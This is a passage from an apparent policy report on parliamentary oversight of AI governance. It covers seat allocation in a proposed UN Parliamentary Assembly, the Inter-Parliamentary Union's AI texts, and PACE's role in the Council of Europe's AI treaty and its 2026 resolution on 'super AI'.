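For India, p^0.4 is about 4,600, and multiplying by 0.0037 gives 17 seats. The factor is approximate: with the 2023 population of the United States, it gives 9.6 seats, which would round to ten, but the draft allocates nine.

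The two-seat minimum affects the allocation as much as the root does. Two seats for each of 193 states take up 386 of the 600 before population has any effect. The 114 states with only the minimum have 38% of the seats and 5.7% of the population, while India and China together have 5.7% of the seats and 36% of the population.

The drafters present this allocation as one of many possible examples and don't say which would be best. They suggest that the treaty could list each country's seats without the formula, as the EU does for the European Parliament, to give governments more room to negotiate. But a list can contain mistakes. The draft gives six seats to Congo (Brazzaville), which has about 6 million people, and only the minimum of two to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than 100 million. The drafters presumably confused the two countries, but if governments adopted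 the list unchanged, the error would be law until they amended it.

### Delegates from unfree states

Critics of a UNPA object that delegates from authoritarian countries would vote as their governments told them. How much this matters depends partly on how many seats those countries would have.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. The United States scores 81 (Free), India 62 (Partly Free) and China 9 (Not Free). Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* rates 59 of the UN's 193 members Not Free. These countries would have 31% of the seats under equal representation, 34% under the draft protocol, 39% under the square root rule and 40% under strict proportionality. Because China is so large, the rules closest to one person, one vote also give Not Free countries the largest shares of seats.

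The Not Free countries would not have a majority under any of these rules, but they would have enough seats to block some decisions. Under the draft protocol they have 205 of the 600 seats. The Second Charter requires two-thirds of each assembly to override a Security Council veto, so if every member voted and these delegates all voted against, an override would fall five votes short. In the General Assembly, the same 59 governments could not by themselves block a two-thirds majority of all 193 members. If their delegates voted together, authoritarian governments would therefore have more power over veto overrides in the chamber meant to represent citizens than in the General Assembly.

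Democracies would hold a majority of seats only if they include countries that Freedom House rates Partly Free, such as India, Indonesia and Mexico. Bummel's study found that electoral democracies would provide between 56.9% and 67.1% of the delegates, and the Global Governance Forum expects a clear democratic majority. Countries rated Free would have fewer than 40% of the seats under the draft protocol. Under strict proportionality they would have about a fifth, since only 21% of the world's people live in such countries, as Democracy Without Borders itself reported. The democratic majority could also shrink. According to Freedom House, 19 countries have fallen from Partly Free to Not Free since 2005, while nine have risen from Partly Free to Free.

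The UNPA Campaign accepts that delegates from autocracies may follow instructions to some degree, and proposes several safeguards. Legislatures, not governments, would choose the delegates and would have to include opposition members. Members would sit by political group and vote by secret ballot, and the statutes could bar governments from tracking their votes or recalling them. The assembly might also judge whether its members were independent.

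These rules could help a delegate who wants to act independently, such as an opposition member from a country where elections are unfair but other parties still win seats. They would help much less where the legislature has no opposition, as in China. Afghanistan has had no parliament since the Taliban took power in 2021, so it could not send any delegates under the campaign's rule. The Second Charter would expel a delegate who obeys instructions from a government, but this would be hard to enforce because loyal delegates rarely need written instructions and frightened delegates will not report them.

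Some safeguards also have side effects. A secret ballot hides a delegate's vote from the government, but also from the voters who are supposed to hold them to account. The Global Governance Forum suggests excluding candidates who face pending cases for financial wrongdoing. A government that controls its prosecutors could then keep an opponent out by opening a case.

The drafters' main defence is that waiting until every UN member is democratic could mean waiting forever, and that the General Assembly already works with authoritarian members. The Global Governance Forum hopes that some countries will start to hold direct elections and that citizens elsewhere will then demand the same. These arguments are reasonable for an advisory assembly, where a delegate voting on orders can do little harm, but weaker for the Second Charter's assembly, where a third of the members could block a decision.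 Governments have sometimes bribed or pressured members of existing international parliaments, so these bodies provide some evidence of how well such safeguards work.

### Few seats for the countries that build AI

Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States and China. Together, these two countries would have 26 of the 600 seats (about 4%) under the draft protocol, 7% under the square root rule, and 1% if every country had the same number of seats. Strict proportionality to population would give them 22%, but four-fifths of those seats would be Chinese. Members from the same country also might not vote as a bloc. American members from different parties, for example, could well disagree about inspections of an American company.

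Those who want the assembly to restrain powerful states would welcome this. The Global Governance Forum argues that large and wealthy states can now impose their will on weaker ones, and that an assembly of citizens' representatives would reduce this advantage. Most members would come from countries that use AI and live with its effects but do not build the most advanced models, so they would have little reason to protect developers from scrutiny.

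The same numbers give the United States and China a reason to stay out. The drafters addressed this problem in budget votes by giving the ten largest contributors extra weight. According to the Global Governance Forum, a scenario in which the others outvote them "is not viable". The draft has no similar protection for the countries that host AI developers, although an inspection regime would depend on their cooperation at least as much as the UN budget depends on its main contributors.

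One way to attract them would be a formula that counts more than population. Joseph Schwartzberg, an American geographer, proposed averaging three figures: a country's share of the world's population, its share of UN contributions and its share of UN membership, which is the same for every state. By his method the United States would have about 9% of the votes and China just under 8%. Those results use old budget figures, and China now pays a much larger share of UN contributions, so updating them would favour China. Governments could in theory also count computing power or the number of frontier developers, but that would give more influence to countries for hosting the industry the assembly is supposed to oversee. Such a formula would also become outdated quickly. The Global Governance Forum decided against a separate protocol on AI because the technology changes so fast that the text could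 be obsolete almost immediately.

If the assembly were only advisory, the United States and China would lose little by holding a small share of the seats, since neither would have to follow an opinion it had voted against. The assembly would lose more if they stayed out, because none of its members could then question, at home, the ministers responsible for most of the leading developers.

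## The Inter-Parliamentary Union's work on AI

Almost every national parliament already belongs to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), whereas governments would have to create a UN Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA). The IPU began working on AI in 2023, before the UN had either of its AI bodies, and has since adopted or helped to write several texts on it. None of these texts is legally binding on parliaments or governments.

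### Members, status and powers

The IPU counts 189 national parliaments, of which 184 are members. The newest member, which joined in October 2026, is the parliament of Naoero, the Pacific island state also known as Nauru. It has 19 legislators for 12,000 people, according to the IPU's British group (BGIPU, 2026). *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (IPU, 2025) notes that fifteen regional parliamentary bodies also take part. Membership does not require free elections, and China, Iran, Nicaragua and Russia all send delegations.

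The US Congress stopped taking part in the IPU in the late 1990s, partly because of a dispute over its dues, and has not returned. It therefore has no vote on the IPU's AI texts, although it has more power than any other legislature over several of the leading AI developers.

The IPU's statutory purpose, as cited in its strategy for 2027–2031 (IPU, 2026), is to work for peace and for "the solid establishment of representative institutions". Much of its work is helping parliaments with training, guidelines and exchanges of experience. Supervising international organisations has never been its main task.

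The UN General Assembly granted the IPU observer status in 2002. IPU representatives can speak and circulate documents in the General Assembly but cannot vote. The status belongs to the organisation and does not give individual members of parliament the right to question UN officials.

IPU resolutions bind neither governments nor the parliaments whose delegates vote for them. In its Statutes, the IPU asks members to submit its resolutions to their own parliament, pass them to the government and report the results to the IPU secretariat, but there is no penalty for failing to do so. The IPU can give an opinion, but it relies on its members to act on it in their own countries.

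### How the 2024 resolution came about

The IPU's main AI text began with a discussion among delegates at its October 2023 Assembly in Angola. The Assembly is a regular meeting of delegations from all member parliaments. Its standing committees prepare most resolutions, and rapporteurs, usually two legislators from different countries, write the first draft. The rapporteurs for the AI text were Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania.

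To prepare, Rempel Garner and Lugangira held three online workshops between January and March 2024, according to their memorandum to their committee, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024). Speakers included Yoshua Bengio, now a co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, and officials from the European Commission and the UN. The committee then debated the subject in Geneva in March, at the same Assembly that adopted a separate resolution on autonomous weapons.

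That month the rapporteurs also wrote to the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which was working on recommendations for global governance. They complained that executives too often took part in international negotiations "without due consultation with the legislative branch", and that governments then made commitments nobody put into practice at home. The rapporteurs asked the advisory body to insist on a role for parliaments at the national, regional and international levels.

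The draft resolution that Rempel Garner and Lugangira submitted on 25 July 2024 does not include this complaint. The two-page draft made nine requests, mostly to parliaments. The rapporteurs asked parliaments to "quickly develop strong legal frameworks" for AI, "urgently" review their existing laws, act against deepfake intimate images and learn more about the technology. They also asked for more international cooperation, but not for any check on the governments that cooperate.

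Delegations from 26 countries then proposed amendments, which the IPU compiled in a 25-page document dated 10 October. By 16 October, the committee had merged what it accepted into a new text, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously the next day with only small changes of wording. The final resolution, the IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024), contains 25 operative paragraphs, the numbered requests that follow the preamble.

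### What the delegates added, weakened and dropped

The table follows the amendments that mattered most for international governance and for oversight.

| Subject | Draft of 25 July | Proposed amendment | Final text of 17 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN talks on AI | Nothing | Romania: the IPU should explore parliamentary input to "the future Global Dialogue on AI Governance" and other UN processes | The same request, but for "multilateral organizations" in general |
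| UN Internet Governance Forum | Nothing | Switzerland: more involvement of parliamentarians, including through the forum's parliamentary track | Nothing |
| Framework Convention on AI | Nothing | France, Germany, Lithuania and Romania: welcome or recall the treaty | Nothing |
| Global rules | Parliaments should help to set global standards | Germany: work towards one agreed regulatory framework | Parliaments should help to set global standards; the preamble regrets that there is no agreed framework |
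| Sovereignty | Nothing | Nicaragua: respect the sovereignty of each state | Any initiative to regulate AI should recognise national sovereignty |
| Regulators | Nothing | France: set up bodies to supervise AI development | Nothing |
| Parliamentary bodies | Nothing | Thailand: create AI bodies in parliaments and scrutinise governments' algorithms more closely | "Specialized bodies", as one way for parliaments to build capacity |
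| Accountability of AI users and companies | Nothing | France: legal duties of transparency and redress for victims; Bahrain: disclosure by companies of how they use data | Both, almost unchanged |

On international governance, the final text is longer than the draft but vaguer than several of the amendments. Only Romania's proposal named the Global Dialogue, which governments had agreed to create a few weeks earlier. The committee kept the idea but removed the name. Romania had also wanted to welcome the Global Digital Compact, the agreement behind the Dialogue, by name, but the resolution refers only to "ongoing initiatives" with the same aims. The final text omits Pakistan's proposal to give the UN "a leading role" in AI governance.

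It is more surprising that the resolution omits the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. The convention, the first binding treaty on AI, had opened for signature six weeks earlier, and four delegations wanted to mention it. But a unanimous vote for the reference would have required the support of Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022, and of many countries that had no part in the negotiations. The committee presumably valued unanimity more than the reference. As a result, the resolution does not direct parliaments to the treaty's ratification, on which many of them have a vote.

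The delegates also made the language calmer. The draft expressed alarm at AI's "considerable impacts" on democracy, while the final text only notes that AI has impacts. "Preventing risk" became "mitigating risks", "urgently" became "give priority to", and "quickly" was removed. They did not soften the passage on technology companies, which delegates from parliaments of every kind could agree to criticise much more easily than governments. India proposed replacing the draft's alarm about corporate lobbying with a line about companies working together on safe AI. The committee kept the alarm and added complaints from Germany and Thailand about control of training data and the manipulation of personal data. Sweden's proposal to also accuse "totalitarian states" of lobbying for self-serving rules failed.

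The resolution advanced parliamentary oversight a little. Legislators who follow it would pass laws that hold public and private users of AI accountable, and might set up a specialised committee. But neither the draft nor the final text contains the word "oversight" or a request that parliaments find out what their ministers are negotiating. IPU staff nevertheless described the resolution as a call for parliamentary oversight when they prepared a follow-up session for April 2025 (IPU, 2025). That reading is generous, because a new AI committee could question a minister about the Global Dialogue, but the resolution doesn't suggest it.

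The resolution sets no deadline and asks for no reports. A parliament that ignored it would breach only the general duty in the Statutes.

### The Kuala Lumpur Declaration

A year later, the IPU held a conference on AI in Kuala Lumpur with the Malaysian parliament, the UN Development Programme and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA), which links legislatures in Commonwealth countries. More than 200 legislators and parliamentary staff from 65 countries attended, and on 30 November 2025 they issued the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025).

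Its 13 recommendations are more practical than the resolution. About half concern parliaments' own knowledge and equipment. Parliaments should assess their readiness for AI, train members, find outside experts, govern their own use of AI, share experience and help design a common AI platform for parliamentary work. Others deal with public debate, gaps in existing law, gender bias and the use of AI in election campaigns.

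Two recommendations directly concern oversight, saying that parliaments should create or strengthen bodies with a mandate to scrutinise how AI is developed and used, and should hold governments to account for progress on national AI strategies. A third is that parliaments should engage with international discussions. None of the three covers what a government agrees to abroad. The closest passage comes before the recommendations, where the participants urge parliaments "to hold governments accountable for advancing international cooperation", but a minister could meet that standard by attending a summit, regardless of what its declaration contained.

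The same opening part includes the call for red lines, meaning limits that AI must never cross. The participants wanted governments, companies and others to agree on these limits rapidly, but they did not propose any or include the subject in the 13 recommendations.

The declaration is the only one of the IPU's AI texts with a timetable for follow-up. Its signatories called on all parliaments to send a progress update by 1 June 2026, and on the organisers to publish a status report by 1 August. The request came from conference participants, many of them staff, and most parliaments had no one there. In autumn 2026 the IPU's *Artificial intelligence* page listed an issue brief, a guide on children's rights and a set of case studies as its latest publications. It did not list a status report, though the organisers may have published one elsewhere.

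### The Istanbul motion and the turn to extreme risks

On 18 April 2026, at the IPU Assembly in Istanbul, the Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights adopted the motion *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (IPU, 2026). The motion has less authority than a resolution because the full Assembly did not adopt it. The IPU (2026) lists it in the proceedings among the committees' documents. The Assembly's resolutions in Istanbul dealt with recovery after conflicts, the world economy and ceasefires.

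The committee asked member parliaments to do four things:

- carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, starting with whatever is most urgent at home
- name legislators and staff to take part in exchanges on AI policy and stay in regular contact with the IPU secretariat
- engage in international talks on AI, including at the UN, so that parliaments' views are represented
- give members and staff independent expertise and training.

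The second request would help the IPU learn what parliaments are doing, but it would not oblige them to report. The motion sets no deadline and contains no reminder of the progress updates, which were due in six weeks. It also omits red lines, the boldest demand from Kuala Lumpur, because the committee endorsed the 13 recommendations and red lines were not among them.

The IPU organised events in Geneva in July, during the week of the first Global Dialogue, and co-hosted a side event on parliamentary oversight at the Dialogue itself. According to the IPU (2026), speakers said that Jordan tracks progress against its national AI strategy, Romania has proposed a parliamentary AI committee, and British committees and all-party groups follow the subject. A panel at the AI for Good summit the next day discussed how parliaments shape, fund and oversee national strategies. Speakers said that many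 parliaments, especially in poorer countries, lack the technical advice to keep up, and asked international organisations for help. The events produced no joint request to parliaments and nothing for them to report on.

On 29 September 2026 the IPU returned to the subject of red lines with an article, *AI urgently requires democratic leadership*, whose signatories included its president and secretary general. They argued that society must decide democratically which risks from AI to accept and which boundaries AI must respect. An issue brief for legislators, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence: The role of parliaments in addressing extreme risks*, followed in October. It sets out steps they can take on accountability, public safety and international cooperation.

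The IPU also planned a webinar on the subject. The announcement, the IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, names four dangers on which independent experts have concentrated:

- offensive cyber capabilities, including threats to the command of nuclear weapons
- help for non-experts who want to make biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

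It also refers to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched at the UN in September 2025 for a binding international agreement on prohibited uses and capabilities. The organisers wanted parliaments to draw public attention to unacceptable risks and press for urgent action nationally and internationally. The listed speakers included Lori Trahan, a US Representative who co-sponsored a bill on oversight of advanced AI. Individual American legislators can speak at IPU events, although Congress is not a member.

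These publications go well beyond the 2024 resolution, which contains nothing on weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, but they have much less formal backing from parliaments. Delegations from parliaments around the world voted for the resolution, whereas the Kuala Lumpur text came from a conference, the Istanbul motion came from one committee, and the autumn article carries the names of IPU office-holders. A legislator who wants to quote the IPU to a minister on red lines can therefore cite its leaders, but not a vote by her own parliament's delegation. If the same demands were put to the full Assembly, the amendments of 2024 suggest they would meet resistance.

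### What access legislators have to UN forums

The IPU has tried from the start to win parliaments a place in the Global Dialogue. At the launch meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, its secretary general, Martin Chungong, asked for parliaments to be "at the table" and offered the IPU as a facilitator. He argued that legislators are not technical experts but balance competing interests every day, and that the Dialogue needs this political perspective (Chungong 2025, *Discours de M. Martin Chungong, Secrétaire général de l'UIP*). As precedents, he noted that two prominent parliamentarians had sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and that the UN's Internet Governance Forum had a parliamentary track.

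The IPU's chief official spoke at the launch, and ten months later the IPU had a side event in Geneva. The CPA's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) uses a more official-sounding description of the same event, a "dedicated session during the Global Dialogue". The IPU's headline went further and placed parliaments at "the heart of global AI talks". Side events normally run alongside the official programme, and nobody has to take up what the speakers say. The Dialogue's co-chairs were free to use the discussion in their summary or leave it out.

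Legislators had no vote in Geneva, but the meeting made no decisions. The lack of a vote will matter more in the 2027 consultations on "common understandings", where parliaments have no place of their own. A legislator could attend only if her government included her in its delegation. Otherwise, she could follow the consultations only if the government shared the drafts.

Legislators have a more regular place at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Since 2019 the forum has included a parliamentary track, a series of sessions where members of parliament can meet, question experts and company representatives, and publish joint messages. The IPU can also organise ordinary sessions there, as it did in June 2025 with a discussion of AI laws that Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From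 Parliaments* summarises. But the forum takes no binding decisions, so although the track guarantees legislators a hearing, it doesn't give them a vote either.

The AI summits offer even less certainty because each host sets the programme. The IPU's secretary general spoke in a session on AI and democracy at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 (The Tribune, *Democracy cannot function in absence of accountability*, 2026), but the next host does not have to invite his successor.

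A parliamentary track at the Global Dialogue would be a realistic next step. It would cost little, and the UN already runs a similar track elsewhere, which Switzerland's delegation asked in 2024 for the IPU to support. The Dialogue's track would be more useful if the co-chairs had to attend and answer questions, and if legislators saw the draft summary before the meeting ended. The IPU could do part of this without waiting for the UN by inviting the co-chairs to its own Assembly. UN officials already speak there, as the High Commissioner for Refugees did in the general debate in Istanbul, but they come as guests and would face no consequences for declining to answer.

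### Whether the UN already has a parliamentary side

In 2005 the IPU's secretary-general saw little sense in the separate assembly that the UNPA campaign wants, and the IPU's work on AI follows the same reasoning. Parliaments work at home, where they turn international commitments into law, approve the money for them and hold governments to account. Tulia Ackson, then the IPU's president, told the Istanbul Assembly that parliaments complement traditional diplomacy through legislative oversight and by keeping up dialogue when official channels are under strain. On this view, the UN's parliamentary side consists of the national parliaments, and the IPU connects them and speaks for them in New York and Geneva.

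In *The case for a UN Parliamentary Assembly and the Inter-Parliamentary Union*, Bummel agrees with much of this description but considers the IPU's work only half of what is needed. He says the IPU helps parliaments carry out policies that governments have already agreed, while a UN Parliamentary Assembly would oversee the UN itself. He concludes that the two would complement each other and that the IPU would become more important if a world parliament ever emerged. As an intermediate step, he considers a UN Parliamentary Network, which could help prepare for an assembly.

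As a leader of the UNPA campaign, Bummel has good reason to play down the rivalry with the IPU. The two bodies would compete for access to the same UN officials and for the time of the relatively few legislators interested in global institutions. A UN with its own assembly might also have less reason to consult an outside association like the IPU. The IPU therefore has reason to be wary, but it has not ruled out UN reform. According to BGIPU, the programme for the IPU's Assembly in Arusha in October 2026 included a session on reviewing the UN Charter.

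The IPU's record on AI supports Bummel on the facts. In three years it has advised parliaments, trained their staff and asked the UN to include them. It has not supervised the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, and has no right to. Its working method also makes sharp criticism difficult. Delegates speak for their parliaments and look for a text that all can accept, which is why the references to the Global Dialogue and the Framework Convention were dropped. Members of a UNPA would vote as individuals, and a majority could have kept both references.

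This would not necessarily have changed anything. A resolution passed by a narrow majority in a UNPA would be no more binding than the IPU's, and parliaments whose delegates had voted against it would feel little obligation to act on it. Like the IPU today, an advisory UNPA could question the Dialogue's co-chairs only if they agreed to come. Its main advantage would be a permanent place inside the UN, with regular reports and staff to examine them. The IPU's advantage is that it already reaches nearly every legislature that can question a minister or refuse a treaty. Neither body could make up for the absence of the US Congress. Congress would be entitled to seats in a UNPA because the US is a UN member, but it could leave them empty, as it has done at the IPU for more than 25 years.

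## The Council of Europe's assembly and the first AI treaty

The Framework Convention on AI is the only AI treaty that an international assembly of legislators had a formal role in making. The Council of Europe drew up the treaty, and its member governments must obtain the opinion of its parliamentary assembly, PACE, before they adopt a treaty. PACE gave its opinion in April 2024 and proposed eleven amendments, but the governments adopted the treaty a month later without any of them.

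### Who sits in PACE and what its texts can do

PACE has 306 seats for 46 member states. Each national parliament sends between two and 18 of its members, depending on the country's size, and the same number of substitutes. Small countries have more seats per person. A German member represents about 4.7 million people, and a member from San Marino about 17,000. Each delegation has to reflect the balance of parties in its parliament, so opposition politicians take part.

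The members meet in Strasbourg for about four weeks a year, and a smaller Standing Committee can adopt texts between sessions. Most members belong to one of the five cross-national political groups listed in PACE's *Autumn Session 2026*, and they vote as individuals. PACE can therefore decide by majority on subjects where the IPU seeks consensus. But individual votes can also be bought, as a corruption scandal over Azerbaijan showed.

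Governments meet separately in the Committee of Ministers, made up of the foreign ministers or, for most of the year, their ambassadors. This committee adopts treaties, and PACE cannot overrule it. PACE elects the Council's Secretary General and the judges of the European Court of Human Rights, but on policy it can only adopt texts, which come in three main kinds.

| Text | Addressed to | Votes needed | Must the ministers answer? |
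|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Governments, parliaments, companies or PACE itself | More than half of those cast | No |
| Recommendation | Committee of Ministers | Two-thirds of those cast | Yes, with a formal reply |
| Opinion | Committee of Ministers, usually at its request | Two-thirds of those cast | No, but they must wait for it before they adopt a treaty |

The parliaments of Canada, Israel and Mexico send observers to PACE, who can speak but not vote. The US Congress sends none, although the United States is an observer state of the Council of Europe and helped to negotiate the AI treaty. Congress is also absent from the IPU.

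### The call for a treaty in 2020

In October 2020 the Standing Committee asked the Committee of Ministers to support a binding legal instrument on AI, possibly a convention. According to PACE's *Establishing a ‘legally binding instrument’ for democratic governance of AI*, the accompanying resolution passed unanimously. The resolution followed a report by Deborah Bergamini, an Italian legislator, and was one of a series of texts that also covered policing, discrimination, health care, work, brain-computer interfaces and self-driving vehicles.

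In a later report to PACE, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) writes that the members wanted a comprehensive instrument that would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, apply to everyone involved and include mechanisms to ensure that states implemented it. The members did not trust companies to regulate themselves, because voluntary principles "do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight and accountability". They wanted the few large firms that develop AI to come under such oversight.

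The Council of Europe dates the treaty process to 2019, when a committee of government experts known as CAHAI began to study whether a treaty was feasible. PACE's recommendation supported work already under way. In 2021 the ministers decided that a successor committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), should prepare a legal instrument. The treaty is binding and covers the life cycle of AI systems, as PACE had asked, but the governments might well have reached the same decision without PACE's recommendation.

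### A seat in the plenary but not in the drafting group

The CAI met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. Its negotiators came from the 46 member states, the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Another 68 people represented civil society, universities and industry.

Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, then a member of Iceland's parliament, represented PACE, whose sub-committee on AI she had chaired. She attended several plenary meetings, sent in written comments and proposed wording. But the governments did much of the drafting in a separate group that met before each plenary. Only the EU and states that might join the treaty could take part, so Ævarsdóttir could not attend. Her rights in the negotiations were similar to those of the civil society observers, although PACE is an organ of the Council of Europe, which was writing the treaty.

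The dispute over private companies shows what she missed. In a draft of December 2023, Option A, which she supported, would have applied the treaty to companies and public authorities alike. Options B and C would have imposed looser duties on states with regard to companies. Before the last plenary, new options appeared that would have applied the treaty to companies by default but let a state opt out. She considered one of these an acceptable compromise because it attached strict conditions. The drafting group then agreed instead to let each state choose how to deal with companies, and put this to the plenary at the very end, "with no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

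Some of the pressure came from the US government. Ævarsdóttir quotes an open letter to Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, whose signatories suggested that the United States could claim exceptions if the treaty conflicted with its own law, but objected to it asking every other country to give up safeguards as well.

Ævarsdóttir saw far more of the negotiation than a national legislator normally would. She could follow the arguments for two years and put PACE's position on record before the text was final. This access did not help with the most contested article, though, because the governments settled it in talks she could not attend.

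### Twenty-nine days for an opinion

The CAI sent its draft to the Committee of Ministers on 15 March 2024, and the ministers passed it to PACE on 20 March, asking for an opinion as soon as possible. PACE's legal affairs committee had already appointed Ævarsdóttir as rapporteur, and PACE used its urgent procedure to finish in time. Her report is dated 16 April, and PACE adopted Opinion 303 unanimously on 18 April.

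The foreign ministers adopted the treaty at their annual meeting on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

The Council of Europe's ministers had to wait for the assembly's opinion before adopting the treaty, but they could have adopted the same treaty even if the opinion had been hostile. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* called the assembly's vote indispensable to the procedure, but it was indispensable only to the timing.

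### What PACE asked for and what the treaty contains

In its opinion *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), PACE welcomed the treaty and proposed amendments. The table combines the two amendments on national security and defence.

| PACE's proposal | Final treaty |
|---|---|
| Allow exceptions for national security and defence only where they are necessary and respect international law | States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, though these must respect international law; defence is outside the treaty |
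| Name free and fair elections among the democratic processes that states must protect | Not named |
| Add a duty to preserve health and the environment | No such article |
| Mention courts or judicial review in the rules on complaints | Complaints go to "competent authorities" |
| Mention human review among the safeguards for people whom an AI system affects | Requires effective safeguards but does not mention human review |
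| Include the environment in risk assessments | Assessments cover human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Require states to set up mechanisms for banning, suspending or limiting certain uses | States must assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed |
| Protect whistleblowers | No such article |
| List the powers of national oversight bodies, such as investigating and acting on complaints | Requires the "necessary powers" but does not list them |
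| Invite national parliaments and PACE to follow how states carry out the treaty | No such article |

Several of these proposals would have restored passages that the negotiators had already removed. According to Ævarsdóttir, earlier drafts had contained provisions on health and the environment, human review and whistleblowers, and stronger wording on bans. So the governments had already considered these points, and restoring them would have meant reopening a text on which 57 states and the EU had just agreed.

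Ævarsdóttir disliked the draft's solution for private companies more than almost anything else in it, but she proposed no amendment on it because she thought it unrealistic to expect new negotiations. PACE therefore left its main objection out of its list of amendments, and the more modest requests it did include also failed. An opinion at this stage could have changed the treaty only if governments had been willing to delay it. The same members might have achieved more with a seat in the drafting group a few months earlier.

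### The choice on private companies

Article 3 requires states to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must address the risks of AI in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare how it will do this, and can change its declaration at any time.

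PACE called the different treatment of companies "a significant loophole", since private firms develop and run many AI systems. It asked all member states of the Council of Europe to choose full application when they ratify. This request has had more success than the amendments, though few states have yet had to respond to it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* contains three declarations:

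- Norway will apply the main chapters to private companies. It declared this on the day it signed.
- The EU will do the same through its AI Act, for companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures.

The EU's declaration has the widest reach, because American and Chinese developers also sell in the EU. But the AI Act was already law when the EU signed the treaty, so the declaration gives companies few if any new duties. The other 18 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, have not made declarations and do not have to until they ratify.

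Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private-sector activities and for national security to limit the treaty's effect. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* describes the rule on companies as a "get-out clause". Ævarsdóttir is somewhat more hopeful, because states must report on what they do about companies even if they choose other measures. Other governments can then compare the reports and press states that do little. The national security exemption is worse in this respect, because states don't have to report on it.

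### The Conference of the Parties

States will send these reports to the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's follow-up body, made up of official representatives of the states and organisations that have ratified it. The Conference can identify problems, propose amendments, help to settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Its recommendations are not binding, but the parties should take them into account in good faith. Each party must submit its first report within two years of joining and further reports periodically.

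PACE has no guaranteed role in the Conference. It asked to participate in Opinion 303, and Ævarsdóttir wrote that it would obviously want to attend as an observer. Under the treaty, the Conference is to cooperate with "relevant stakeholders", including through public hearings, which could include legislators. But they would attend by invitation, with much the same status as a company or campaign group.

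Ævarsdóttir modelled the request for a parliamentary role on Article 70 of the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women, which invites national parliaments to take part in monitoring and PACE to review implementation regularly. More countries from outside Europe helped negotiate the AI treaty. Their parliaments have no vote in PACE, so their governments may have seen little reason to give it a role. This does not explain why the proposed invitation to national parliaments also failed, since it would have treated every country alike.

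The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) could still obtain observer status without an amendment to the treaty. The Conference of the Parties must adopt its rules of procedure within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, and it could use them to let PACE attend its meetings and receive the states' reports. PACE could then compare what governments tell the Conference with what PACE members know from their own countries.

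### Two years on, a treaty not in force

The Conference has not met because the treaty is not yet in force. As of October 2026, the treaty had 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are.

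Those countries will probably come from a fairly short list. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, because the EU acts for them here. Of the Council's other 19 member states, 15 have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed as non-members. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports that a September conference in Zurich discussed how Switzerland could move towards ratification.

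The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The Conference would then have until spring 2028 to adopt its rules, and the first parties would have until spring 2029 to report, nearly five years after the ministers adopted the text.

One explanation for the delay is that signing takes little effort and brings most of the credit. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes an analysis by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law". It is legally binding in form, but for now it mainly lets governments show support for AI rules based on human rights. Signatories already have one obligation, to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification takes more effort, because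 ministries have to check national law and parliaments often have to vote. It would also start the work of the Conference, where governments might gradually face common expectations about what the treaty's general wording requires.

This makes national parliaments more important than PACE for now. PACE members can ask their ministers at home when a ratification bill will arrive and which declaration on private companies will accompany it. In Opinion 303, PACE asked its sub-committee on AI to promote ratification. The only party so far is the EU, and the parliaments of its member states do not need to ratify separately.

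### Resolution 2662 and "super AI"

PACE returned to the subject on 24 June 2026 with a much more ambitious text, Resolution 2662, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026). In it, members called on states to ratify the convention quickly and listed many other measures, from media literacy to competition law. PACE's *Vote on Resolution* records 91 votes in favour, three against and two abstentions. Fewer than a third of the 306 members therefore voted.

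The rapporteur was again Deborah Bergamini, who had written the report behind the 2020 call for a treaty. Her committee held three hearings in 2025, with witnesses from OpenAI, Mistral AI and Palantir as well as a political philosopher and a civil society lawyer. PACE held a conference on AI with the UK Parliament in London that December.

In its boldest request, the fourteenth of fifteen, PACE asks member and observer states to consider setting limits that developers of some technologies must not cross, and temporarily halting work on "super AI". PACE uses this term for a system that would surpass human abilities and might develop its own consciousness and escape human control.

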